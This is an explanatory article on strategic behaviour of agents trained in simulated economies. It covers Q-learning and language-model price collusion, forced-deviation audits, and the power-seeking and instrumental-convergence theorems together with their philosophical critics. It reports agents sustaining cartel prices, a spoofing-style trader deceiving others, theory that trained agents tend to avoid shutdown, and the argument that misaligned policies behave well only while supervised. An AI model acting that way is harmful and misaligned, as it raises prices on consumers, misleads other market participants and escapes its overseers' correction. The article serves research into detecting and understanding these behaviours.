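# Strategic and instrumental behaviour in agents trained in simulated economies

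## What counts as strategic and instrumental behaviour in a simulated economy

A simulated economy is a computer model in which software agents set prices, trade, produce goods or gather resources, and receive a numerical score, usually profit. Economists use these models to study what may happen when firms let learning software set prices or trade. Computer scientists use them to study how agents behave when they share an environment. In some of these experiments, the agents learned behaviour that no programmer had specified, such as setting prices well above the competitive level. The outcome alone does not establish whether such behaviour amounts to collusion, deception or power-seeking.

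Agents trained in different ways can behave alike. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices in a two-firm market where each unit cost a firm 1 to supply. One model trained against a "tit-for-tat" rival, which always copied the model's last price, and another against a "cheater", which kept undercutting it. Each model was then paired with a copy of itself. In both pairs, the copies charged 2 and earned about one and a half times what competing firms would earn. Prices hardly moved in either market, so an observer could not have told the two apart.

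Tran and Yu then forced one firm in each market to cut its price by 10% for a single period. Among the copies trained against tit-for-tat, the other firm did not respond, and the firm that cut its price gained. Among the copies trained against the cheater, the other firm matched the full cut one period later, most of the reduction remained eight periods later, and the firm that cut first lost money. The result is fragile, because only four of the nine training runs against the cheater produced copies that made the cut unprofitable. Still, it shows that firms can charge the same price while following quite different policies.

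### How reinforcement learning works in a market

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that brought more reward. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the reference point for later work on pricing agents, illustrates the basic terms. In its experiment, two firms simultaneously choose a price from a list of 15 in each period. The state is what an agent observes before it chooses, here both firms' prices in the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. The action is the price it posts, and the reward is its profit in that period. The policy is the rule, learned or written, by which it chooses an action in each state.

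These agents learn by Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a: an estimate of all the profit that will follow from posting price a in state s. With 225 states and 15 prices the table has 3,375 cells. After each period the algorithm updates only the cell it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is taken over the prices a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. At 0.95, the value in the main experiment, profit ten periods away counts about 60% as much as profit now. At zero, the agent is myopic and ignores future profit. Other firms enter the formula only through the prices they post and their effect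 on the agent's profit, and it has no terms for agreements or punishment.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out how good the other actions are. The algorithm therefore makes it explore by posting random prices some of the time. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, every price is random at the start, about two-thirds are random after 100,000 periods, and fewer than 2% are random after a million. Much of the later dispute over these agents is about what they failed to learn because they tried some actions too rarely.

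Two Q-learners keep separate tables and learn from each other's behaviour. In self-play, the rivals are copies of the single policy being trained. A language model's policy is stored in its weights rather than in a table, and training raises the probability of answers that earned more reward than comparable ones.

Four kinds of environment recur in this research. In a pricing game, firms repeatedly set prices and customers choose which firm to buy from. In order-book trading, agents post offers to buy and sell an asset and an exchange matches them, though some studies replace the order book with a single market maker who sets one price based on the total of all orders. In a resource economy, agents gather, make and exchange scarce goods. In a simulated business, one agent runs a whole firm, such as a shop, and must order stock, set prices and deal with suppliers and customers.

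### The Nash level, the monopoly level and the profit index

Prices are high only relative to a benchmark. The competitive benchmark is the Nash level, the price or profit at which no firm gains by changing its own action alone. The monopoly level is the price or profit the firms would reach by maximising their joint profit. In Calvano and colleagues' market, which Tran and Yu also used, the unit cost is 1, the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925.

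The profit index places an observed profit between these benchmarks:

profit index = (profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 when firms earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn what a monopolist owning both would. In this market, each firm earns about 0.223 per period at the Nash price and 0.338 at the monopoly price. If both firms set a price of 2, each earns 0.333, so the index is (0.333 − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223), or about 0.96. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues averaged 0.85.

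The profit index does not identify a price, because firms charging 2, which is above the monopoly price, would earn almost exactly the same as firms charging about 1.85. The index can also be negative. Before any training, one of Tran and Yu's models set its price at roughly seven times its cost, sold very little and scored −1.69.

Papers also use "collusion index" for different measures, so figures published under the same label are not always comparable. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) calls one firm's profit-based index "profit gain" and the average over both firms the "collusion index". In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) compute their "collusion index" from prices instead. If both firms charged a price of 2, they would score 0.96 on the profit measure and 1.17 on the price measure.

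### Harm, strategy and intention

Saying that some algorithms "colluded" can mean that the outcome hurt someone, that the agents' policies respond to one another in a way that sustains the outcome, or that the agents intended it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The outcome is enough to show harm, provided the benchmark is sound, the result holds over many independent runs and it is clear who loses. The benchmark needs some care. The 15 prices available in Calvano and colleagues' experiment do not include the exact Nash price, and firms that settled on the nearest available price above it would score about 0.12 without any coordination. A model can also cause harm without being clever. The one that asked seven times its cost harmed its customers, although it harmed itself more.

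A claim about strategy concerns what an agent would do in situations that normal play never produces. For example, collusion is enforced when firms keep prices or trades away from the Nash level because a firm that deviated would be punished. Calvano and colleagues insisted on this because Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had found in 2008 that Q-learners held back output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and no regard for the future. Such agents cannot punish anyone, so Calvano and colleagues read the result as a possible failure to learn.

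To find out whether a firm is enforcing a price, an experimenter has to make its rival deviate and watch how the firm responds (a forced-deviation test). A price cut in response isn't necessarily punishment. Tran and Yu calculate that in this market, even a firm that cares only about its current profit will cut its own price by roughly 0.4 for each unit its rival cuts, because a lower price has become its best response. To count as punishment, the cut has to be larger than that, and the deviation has to lose money for the rival.

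Even a response that looks like punishment may not be punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners and reproduced the familiar pattern, in which the rival's price drops after a cut and then both prices recover. But the rival's price also dropped when they forced a price increase, which is hard to explain as punishment for cheating. And although a one-period cut usually lost money, the best deviation plan against each frozen policy gained 17.5% on average. They conclude that a claim about mechanism should survive comparison with random policies, a change of partner and a full calculation of whether deviating is profitable. They do not dispute the harm, since prices in their runs were about two-thirds of the way from the Nash to the monopoly level.

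That is a demanding standard, and small failures matter less than large ones. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained a newer type of algorithm that can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. Where punishment did not support the high prices, agents typically gave up only a few hundredths of a percent by not deviating, which is a small mistake.

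Intention is even harder to define, and many machine-learning researchers avoid the word. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines it in a way that can be tested by observing behaviour. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent when guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to receive it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

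The definition matters for the cheater-trained model. During training, the cheater returned to the monopoly price whether or not the model responded to its price cut, and matching the cut was profitable in the following period. Matching did not deter the cheater, so deterrence cannot be why training favoured matching, even though two copies of the model do deter each other. Tran and Yu therefore call the enforcement a by-product.

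The test has limits when applied to trained agents. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural definition agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs only if the agent stays optimal when circumstances change. A finished price table does not meet this condition. Its only input is two past prices, so an experimenter cannot give it the information that an outcome is guaranteed.

Language models allow a closer test of whether an agent's behaviour depends on future gain. In one market where GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had reached cartel-like prices, Tran and Yu changed only the model's objective and kept its written plan, which included matching price cuts. When the model had to maximise total profit, it matched cuts in full. When only the current period counted, it lowered its price by 0.40 for each unit of a rival's cut, about what current profit alone would justify. The matching therefore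 depended on future gain, at least in this comparison, which covered one session and four forced cuts.

The plan alone would have been poor evidence. Tran and Yu found talk of price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of the responses of openly available models that never retaliated. To claim that a model represents a plan, a researcher would have to connect its writing or its internal activity to its behaviour.

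### Instrumental behaviour, power and deception

Instrumental behaviour brings no reward itself but helps to obtain reward later. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that, to fetch coffee, acquires beans, operates the machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. Under their definition, the robot intends each step because it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. Most instrumental behaviour is mundane. A shop behaves instrumentally when it buys stock on Monday to sell on Tuesday, and an agent that never did this could not run a business.

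Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from a given situation. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a theoretical paper about policies that are already optimal, gives money as an example because it is useful for many ends. The paper counts an action as power-seeking if it leads to states in which the agent has more power.

In a game scored on money, accumulating money does not show that an agent is seeking power. Money is the reward, so an agent trained on that score would collect it even if the money could buy nothing. Accumulation therefore cannot distinguish an agent that values money as a means to other things from one that has only learned to raise its score.

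Control over a supplier or a rival is more informative. An agent running a shop might pay extra for a contract that bars the town's only wholesaler from serving a competing shop. The contract lowers the agent's score on the day of signing and can raise it only later, through what it lets the agent do or stops the competitor from doing. But the agent may have wanted only reliable deliveries, or may have accepted the first contract on offer. An experimenter could guarantee deliveries and see whether a newly trained agent still pays for exclusivity, then guarantee that the competitor will close and see whether the payments stop. Before calling the result power, one would also want to know that the contract would still be valuable under other goals, such as maximizing units sold instead of profit.

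Deception means causing another party to hold a false belief because that belief serves the agent's goal. Most of the dispute is over whether "because" requires intention. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, do not require it and define deception by its effects: a signal leads the receiver to a mistaken belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition excludes language models' ordinary errors, which bring the model no such benefit. An earlier survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2023), similarly describes deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some end other than truth. It acknowledges that some people will object to the term when the system may not "know" that it is doing this.

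The effects-based definition suits trained agents better, but it still refers to beliefs. Chen, Fang and colleagues measure the receiver's mistake against what the *sender* believes, and a price table probably has no beliefs. For simple agents, an experimenter can use the true state of the market instead, and can then test whether a trader profits by misleading others without deciding whether it has a mind. Suppose a trader places a large buy order, sells to others once they have raised their bids, and then cancels the order. If its profit disappears when the others cannot see the order, the profit came from what they inferred from it. If training with such orders hidden also no longer produces them, the reward had favoured misleading others.

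### Trained agents and prompted agents

A trained agent is one whose policy was shaped by reward in the economic environment under discussion. A prompted agent is a language model told to pursue profit but given no further training in that environment. Trained agents can also be language models, as Tran and Yu's small models are. Reward may also have shaped a prompted agent earlier, since developers commonly use RL on other tasks before they release a model.

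An experimenter can learn what training does to an agent by holding the market fixed and changing the reward, the discount factor or the rival. The model that initially set its price at seven times its cost moved close to the Nash price after self-play. Against the tit-for-tat rival, it learned to hold the monopoly price if future profit counted and to undercut to the Nash level if it did not. Tran and Yu can attribute those differences to training because nothing else changed.

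A prompted agent doesn't allow this comparison. If it raises prices or threatens a competitor, the cause may be text about cartels in its training data, earlier training on unrelated tasks, or the wording of its instructions. Tran and Yu tested how much incidental detail matters by multiplying every price and cost by ten. This changes only the unit of currency, so the price index at each equilibrium stays the same. Yet under their own prompt, the index changed in six of seven sets of prompted pricing agents, falling from 0.96 to 0.25 for Qwen3-32B, for example. Such results matter to a firm about to give a model that prompt, but they are not evidence that the model learned anything from earning profit.

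## When maximising reward favours gaining resources and options

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals should show similar instrumental behaviour, because a few things, such as resources and continued operation, help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off because it could then play no more games.

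*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis its usual form. It lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as convergent means. Each would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because people can have good reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it. He also notes that an agent may do better not to invest in resources if it has no easy way to acquire or use them, and that a very strong preference for the present can discourage investment.

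### Power as average optimal value

Bostrom's "wide range" of goals is too loose to calculate with. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* replaces it with a probability distribution over reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every state of the environment. For a reward function R, let V*(s) be the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect starting from state s. The average of V* over the distribution measures how well placed an agent in s would be before anyone knew what it was going to pursue. The paper's definition of power adjusts this average in two ways:

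power(s) = (1 − δ)/δ · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step, so that power does not grow without limit as the discount factor δ approaches 1. A state's power depends on the distribution over reward functions. If all the weight falls on a function that gives reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

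A small example shows how power and optimal behaviour can differ. A trader can take outcome A now, or hold cash, which pays nothing, for one step and then choose among outcomes B, C and D. The chosen outcome pays a constant amount in every step from then on. The four amounts are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the trader knows them all before it decides.

If A pays a per step, taking it is worth a + δa + δ²a + …, which equals a/(1 − δ). If the best of the other three pays m, waiting is worth δm/(1 − δ), because the payments start a step later. Keeping cash is therefore optimal when a < δm. Since a is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself, so the probability we want is the average of δm. The chance that all three later draws fall below x is x³, which makes the average of the largest one 3/4. Hence:

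probability that keeping cash is optimal = 0.75 · δ

This gives a probability of 0.675 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.375 at 0.5. As δ approaches 1, the probability approaches 0.75, because three times out of four the best of the four outcomes is one of the last three. When the discount factor is below two-thirds, the trader should usually take A.

Keeping cash is usually the worse choice for a short-sighted trader, however many later outcomes it makes available. With n later outcomes, the probability that keeping cash is the better choice is δ · n/(n + 1). This never exceeds δ, so at δ = 0.5 it stays below one half even with a million outcomes. A longer wait also lowers the probability. If the trader had to hold its cash for four steps, the probability at δ = 0.9 would fall to 0.49.

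Yet the trader has more power if it keeps its cash. By the definition above, the cash state has a power of 0.75 and outcome A has a power of 0.5, whatever the discount factor. An experimenter who trains agents with short horizons should therefore expect many of them to choose states with less power, and would learn little about what agents with longer horizons would do in the same market.

The reward lost by waiting matters as much as the horizon. If cash paid an amount drawn in the same way as the others, keeping it would be optimal with probability 0.5 + 0.25 · δ, which is never below one half. The trader in the example is impatient because holding cash pays nothing for one step, which in a real market might correspond to a week without sales.

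### What the theorems prove

The general results rest on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the possibilities on the right include a copy of everything on the left, with different states in the same arrangement, plus something extra. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of matching states gives one that makes right better. So among all the ways of distributing a given set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour right as favour left. This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper. The result holds at every discount factor under conditions that keep the two sides separate.

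The cash example does not meet this condition, because B, C and D arrive a step later than A. For such environments, the paper gives a result only for a discount factor of 1, where delays make no difference because reward is averaged over the long run. Optimal policies then tend to end up in the part of the environment with more places to settle. If an agent could either be shut down or settle in any of several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Similarly, most reward functions in Pac-Man make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

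Another result in the paper helps show which economic decisions involve power. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the two states' power differs by at most (1 − δ) times the range of possible rewards, where δ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the difference is at most 0.05. Choosing a price is close to this case, at least when the rival's behaviour is fixed, because the firm can change its price in the next period. Spending its last cash, going bankrupt or signing an exclusive contract is much harder to undo, and an experiment on power needs such decisions.

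The theorems are narrower than the paper's title suggests. They cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and they give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. It is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The more powerful state offers one extra outcome, and going there is a detour for an agent that does not want that outcome.

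### From optimal policies to trained ones

Training rarely produces an optimal policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality and ask whether an agent is retargetable, meaning that a change to its settings, such as its reward function, would redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Their illustration is Pac-Man at a fork, where one way leads to a ghost and the other to a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders put the ghost highest. In each, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives an order under which Pac-Man survives, and the four resulting orders are all different. Pac-Man therefore survives under four of the six orders. In general, if every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes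 has n rearrangements that lead to the larger set, and no two settings share a rearrangement, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set.

This argument covers an agent that picks an outcome at random, as well as one that tries each action for a while and then sticks with whichever earned the most reward. It does not cover an agent that does the same thing whatever its reward, as a weak learner can. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, the DQN algorithm never learns to leave the first room, so no reward placed in another room can change where it ends up. A learner able to explore three more rooms could find a sword there, and swapping the values of the sword and the key in the first room would change where it goes.

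Writing in 2022, Turner and Tadepalli infer that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, and speculate that such algorithms will eventually train agents that seek power in the real world. They say that agents at the time were harmless in this respect because they could not learn the necessary sequences of actions. Similarly, an agent in a simulated economy that spends everything it earns may never have discovered what savings could buy.

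An agent may also not end up pursuing the reward it was trained on. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, agents earned reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Their behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end", and when researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. An agent trained to run a shop could similarly learn to pursue either market share or profit if the two always rose together during training.

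Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random one of the goals compatible with the training record, and then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If shutting down is best under some goal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to often enough. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of these other states makes carrying on best, because the agent can then collect the higher reward repeatedly. Neither state occurred in training, so the altered goal fits the training record just as well. If n states can be swapped with the shutdown state in this way, about n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 75% for three states and 90% for nine.

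The horizon also limits which states can serve, because the agent's discounted visits to a state must add up to more than one. If the agent takes k steps to reach the state and can then stay there, its visits add up to δ^(k − 1)/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. States up to 22 steps away meet this condition when δ is 0.9, but only those one step away do when δ is 0.5.

This result is a proof without experiments, and some of its assumptions are strong. It assumes that the new situation is so different that the agent can never return to a state it saw in training. It also assumes that the goal is chosen at random, which is even more doubtful because training may well favour some compatible goals over others. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that this could make matters worse. A capable policy with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected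 supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high reward it earned would reinforce those goals. This argument doesn't apply to a table of prices, because the policy must be able to predict supervision.

### Objections to the thesis

Several philosophers accept that power is useful but deny that this tells us much about how agents will behave. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be valuable to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he will not try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. An agent whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

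Gallow then tests the thesis by drawing an agent's desires at random and asking whether some kinds of act are more likely than chance to be rational. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. He grants that this alone does not refute the thesis, which is about likelihood. When he works out the likelihoods, he finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, better technology or resources as such. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, so even the bias towards preserving desires is in dispute.

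A common reply is that a superintelligent agent would acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has assumed something about the agent's desires. This answer works well against predictions about an unknown agent, but it has less force in a simulated economy, where the experimenter writes the reward function and can calculate how much reward the agent loses by waiting or saving. Gallow's argument is still useful there as a reason to count those losses, as the discount factor does in the trader's case. His distinction between choices and resources is also less sharp in a market, because money buys choices as long as the agent has something to spend it on.

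Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the prior question of what it means for something to "promote" a goal. The formal theory defines an action as promoting a goal if it raises expected discounted reward. This definition is natural for agents trained by RL, but less obviously right for agents whose goals nobody has written down.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent means, but asks how much it predicts. In many situations no reasonable measure of power ranks the agent's options, so the claim doesn't predict which one the agent will choose. A shop choosing between a larger warehouse and a longer lease may be in this position. Tarsney expects the claim to predict better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the effect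 should be easier to find in a market that a single firm can take over completely than in one with many comparable firms.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that agents have several goals and will not always give up the rest for one, so showing that power would advance a goal does not show that an agent will sacrifice its other goals to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point using the example of nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. Both objections address predictions of human extinction, and they apply only partly to an agent trained on profit alone. Such an agent has no competing goal unless the experimenter adds one, for example by making it pay for the harm it does to customers.

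### When several agents want the same resources

The theorems describe one agent in an environment with fixed rules. In an economy, other agents are part of each agent's environment, and what is left for one depends on what the others take. Suppose a rival ranks B, C and D exactly as the trader does and chooses first. The trader then gets the second-best of the three, which yields 0.5 per step on average, and the probability that keeping cash is optimal drops from 0.75 · δ to 0.5 · δ. At a discount factor of 0.9, that probability is 0.45, so taking A is optimal more often than not.

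The same arithmetic gives the trader a reason to control its rival. Keeping the rival out would raise the average payoff available to the trader from 0.5 to 0.75 per step, so it should be willing to give up some reward to do so, even though its reward has no term for the rival. A shop that gains control of its competitor's wholesale supply would be acting on the same incentive. How often this happens is an open theoretical question. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures that optimal policies with long horizons tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but offers no formal account of when seeking power disempowers others.

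Competition can also weaken the case for accumulating resources. Bostrom notes that a late starter may find nothing left to acquire, and that strategic considerations among agents of similar power complicate the thesis in ways nobody fully understands. One such complication is that an agent can benefit from having fewer options. Omohundro describes an agent that gives itself the goal of retaliating even when doing so leaves it worse off, and reveals this to others so that they have a reason not to harm it. The agent would lose this deterrent if it could still choose to back down.

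Omohundro also expects competition to make agents more rational. An agent with circular preferences will pay for each move in a loop that returns it to where it started, and a rival that notices can take its money repeatedly. In a market, this pressure would push surviving policies closer to the optimal ones that the theorems describe. But it removes only weaknesses that some rival is exploiting, and two agents trained solely against each other may share weaknesses that neither has found.

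### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

Pan and colleagues (2023) built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an early test of these ideas, from 134 text adventure games in which a player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. A language model labelled more than half a million scenes for the power the player's character gains, harm to other characters, and ethical violations such as deception. The benchmark adds these up over a game and compares the total with that of an agent choosing at random. Agents they trained with RL to collect in-game achievements gained more power and did more harm than the random agent. Simple methods of steering the agents reduced the harm, though this conflicted somewhat with scoring well.

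The comparison with a random agent shows that reward pushed behaviour in this direction, but not that the agents sought power as a means to something else. A game's writer may well award achievements for winning a throne or a fortune, in which case the reward is for power or wealth itself. A closer test of the theorems would train agents on many different rewards in the same game and count how many chose the branch with more options.

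## How pricing agents learn to keep prices above the competitive level

Economists have proposed two explanations for why trained agents charge more than the Nash price. The first is that each agent may have learned that its rival would respond to a price cut with low prices, which makes cutting unprofitable. The second is that cutting may be profitable, but the agents failed to learn this because of how they explored and updated their estimates. Most of the evidence comes from the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated in 2020 and from close variants of it. The theorems about power do not explain the high prices, because a firm that can change its price in the next period gains almost no lasting power from the price it sets today.

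### The temptation to undercut

In this market, two firms sell similar but not identical products, and some customers buy neither. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of all customers is:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Economists call this logit demand and often use it in studies of real industries. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to customers; with a smaller number, customers would switch more readily to the cheaper one. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so the first firm's profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁.

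At the Nash price of 1.473, each firm sells to 47% of customers and about 6% buy nothing. At the monopoly price of 1.925, each firm sells to about 36% and 27% buy nothing. Each firm earns more at the monopoly price (0.3375 per period against 0.2229), but either could earn even more by undercutting the other. If the rival charges 1.925, the most profitable price is about 1.66, which earns 0.4117 for that period and leaves the rival with 0.201.

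Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on what the rival does next. The simplest threat in economic theory is the "grim trigger": charge the monopoly price until someone deviates, then charge the Nash price forever. Let πC be the collusive profit per period, πD the profit in the period of the cut, πN the Nash profit and δ the discount factor. A firm that never cuts earns πC + δπC + δ²πC + …, which equals πC/(1 − δ). A firm that cuts earns πD once and πN in every later period. Holding the price is at least as good when:

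πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δ · πN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

In this market, the threshold discount factor is (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or 0.39, where the numerator is the firm's gain in the period of the cut. This agrees with the "about 40%" that Calvano and colleagues report. Their main experiment uses a discount factor of 0.95, so the threat is far stronger than necessary. Even one period at the Nash price, followed by a return to the monopoly price, would deter the cut, because the firm would gain 0.0742 now and lose 0.1146 a period later, a loss worth 0.109 today.

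A lower collusive price is easier to sustain. If both firms charge 1.78, a common outcome in the experiment, the threshold falls to about 0.24 because a firm gains less by undercutting. The condition shows that patient firms could sustain high prices, but not that two algorithms with no knowledge of demand, costs or each other will find a way to do so.

### What the Q-learners learned

Each agent begins with a table of estimates that would be correct if its rival picked prices at random forever. The probability that the agent posts a random price in period t is e^(−βt), where β is 0.000004 in the main experiment. Over a whole session, random exploration alone updates each estimate about 20 times. With a learning rate of 0.15, those updates reduce the weight of the starting value to a few percent. The agents have finished learning when the preferred price in each of the 225 states has stayed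 the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions.

The average profit index of 0.85 varied only moderately with the settings, staying between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. Pricing patterns differed between sessions. In 28% of sessions, both agents charged the same constant price, and in another 37%, each held its own constant price. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two values.

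A single update illustrates how an agent could learn to hold its price. Suppose both agents have settled at 1.78. Each earns 0.322 per period, so the discounted total is 0.322/0.05, or about 6.45. The best available cut is to 1.62, which earns 0.354 immediately. If the next state were also worth 6.45, the update would pull the estimate for cutting towards 0.354 + 0.95 · 6.45, or 6.48, and cutting would look slightly better than holding. But if the rival responds with low prices, the next state is worth less, and a drop of about 0.033, or half of one percent, is enough to make holding the better choice.

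With the same numbers, an agent could easily hold its price by mistake. If its estimate for the cut is just over half a percent too low, it will not cut, whatever the rival would really do.

Calvano and colleagues argue that such a mistake does not explain the high prices, pointing to settings in which punishment cannot work. Agents without memory cannot punish, and their profit index was only slightly above the level that the coarse list of prices would produce anyway. Agents that put little weight on future profits have no reason to fear punishment, and the index fell to 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35, which is just below the threshold for deterrence.

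The second comparison is harder to interpret than it looks. The index began to fall well before the discount factor reached 0.39, and it rose slightly again once the factor dropped below 0.35. Calvano and colleagues attribute the rise to the fact that changing the discount factor also changes how fast the table updates. By their formula, the latest profit carries a weight of α(1 − δ), where α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. That weight is 0.0075 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 13 times as large, 0.0975, at 0.35, so the impatient agents' learning was also much more volatile.

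Prices stayed high under many changes to the market. The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, although human subjects in laboratory experiments rarely collude in groups of that size. Random shifts in demand lowered the index to 0.80 or 0.70, depending on their size. Collusion weakened most when a firm entered and left the market at random, where the index fell below 0.60 and cutting the price was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

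### The forced-deviation test

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent, after training, to undercut its rival for a single period at the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both agents then went back to following their learned policies. On average, the rival cut its own price sharply, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, undercutting reduced the agent's total profit.

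When both agents had settled at a price of 1.78, for example, and one was forced to cut its price, the rival dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the cut. The agent that had undercut typically lost 3–4% of its discounted profit. Tran and Yu built their four-part audit around this test. When they repeated it with Q-learners, they found a similar response, with the rival's cut 1.3 times as large as the forced one.

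The agents' response to small price cuts was the most suggestive evidence of punishment. After a slight undercut, both agents charged less than the undercut price. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would produce this pattern, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away. They also found that profits tended to be higher in settings with harsher responses, with a correlation of 0.76.

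None of the agents learned the grim trigger, which punishes a price cut permanently. Calvano and colleagues suggest that exploration prevents this, because an agent that tries random prices will eventually set off its rival's punishment. Two agents using permanent punishments would then stay at low prices until both happened to try higher prices at the same time. Agents that punish only temporarily can return to high prices after such accidents.

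### Taking turns

In these experiments, both firms set their prices at the same time. In Klein's (2021) *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, they take turns, following an older model in which each price lasts two periods. The firm whose turn it is knows its rival's price for the current period and responds only to that price.

When the list of possible prices was short, Klein's Q-learners converged to collusive equilibria. As the list grew longer, they increasingly settled into cycles in which the two firms behaved differently but prices stayed above the competitive level on average. In the classic form of this cycle, the firms undercut each other in small steps until one returns to a high price. The other then follows, and the undercutting starts again. The firm that raises its price first loses sales until its rival moves, so each would prefer the other to go first.

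Klein's result shows that agents can keep prices above the competitive level without setting them simultaneously. It is weaker evidence about online sellers because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, pricing software can change prices very quickly, and being tied to a price may itself help firms coordinate.

### How prices can stay high by accident

Q-learning updates only the estimated value of the action an agent has just taken. Suppose an agent has no memory and maximizes only its current profit. It last charged 1.62 when its rival was charging 1.43, and earned 0.18. Later, both agents settle at 1.78 and earn 0.32 each. A cut to 1.62 would now earn 0.35, but the agent's estimate for that price is still 0.18. Once exploration has faded, the agent keeps charging 1.78 and never corrects the estimate.

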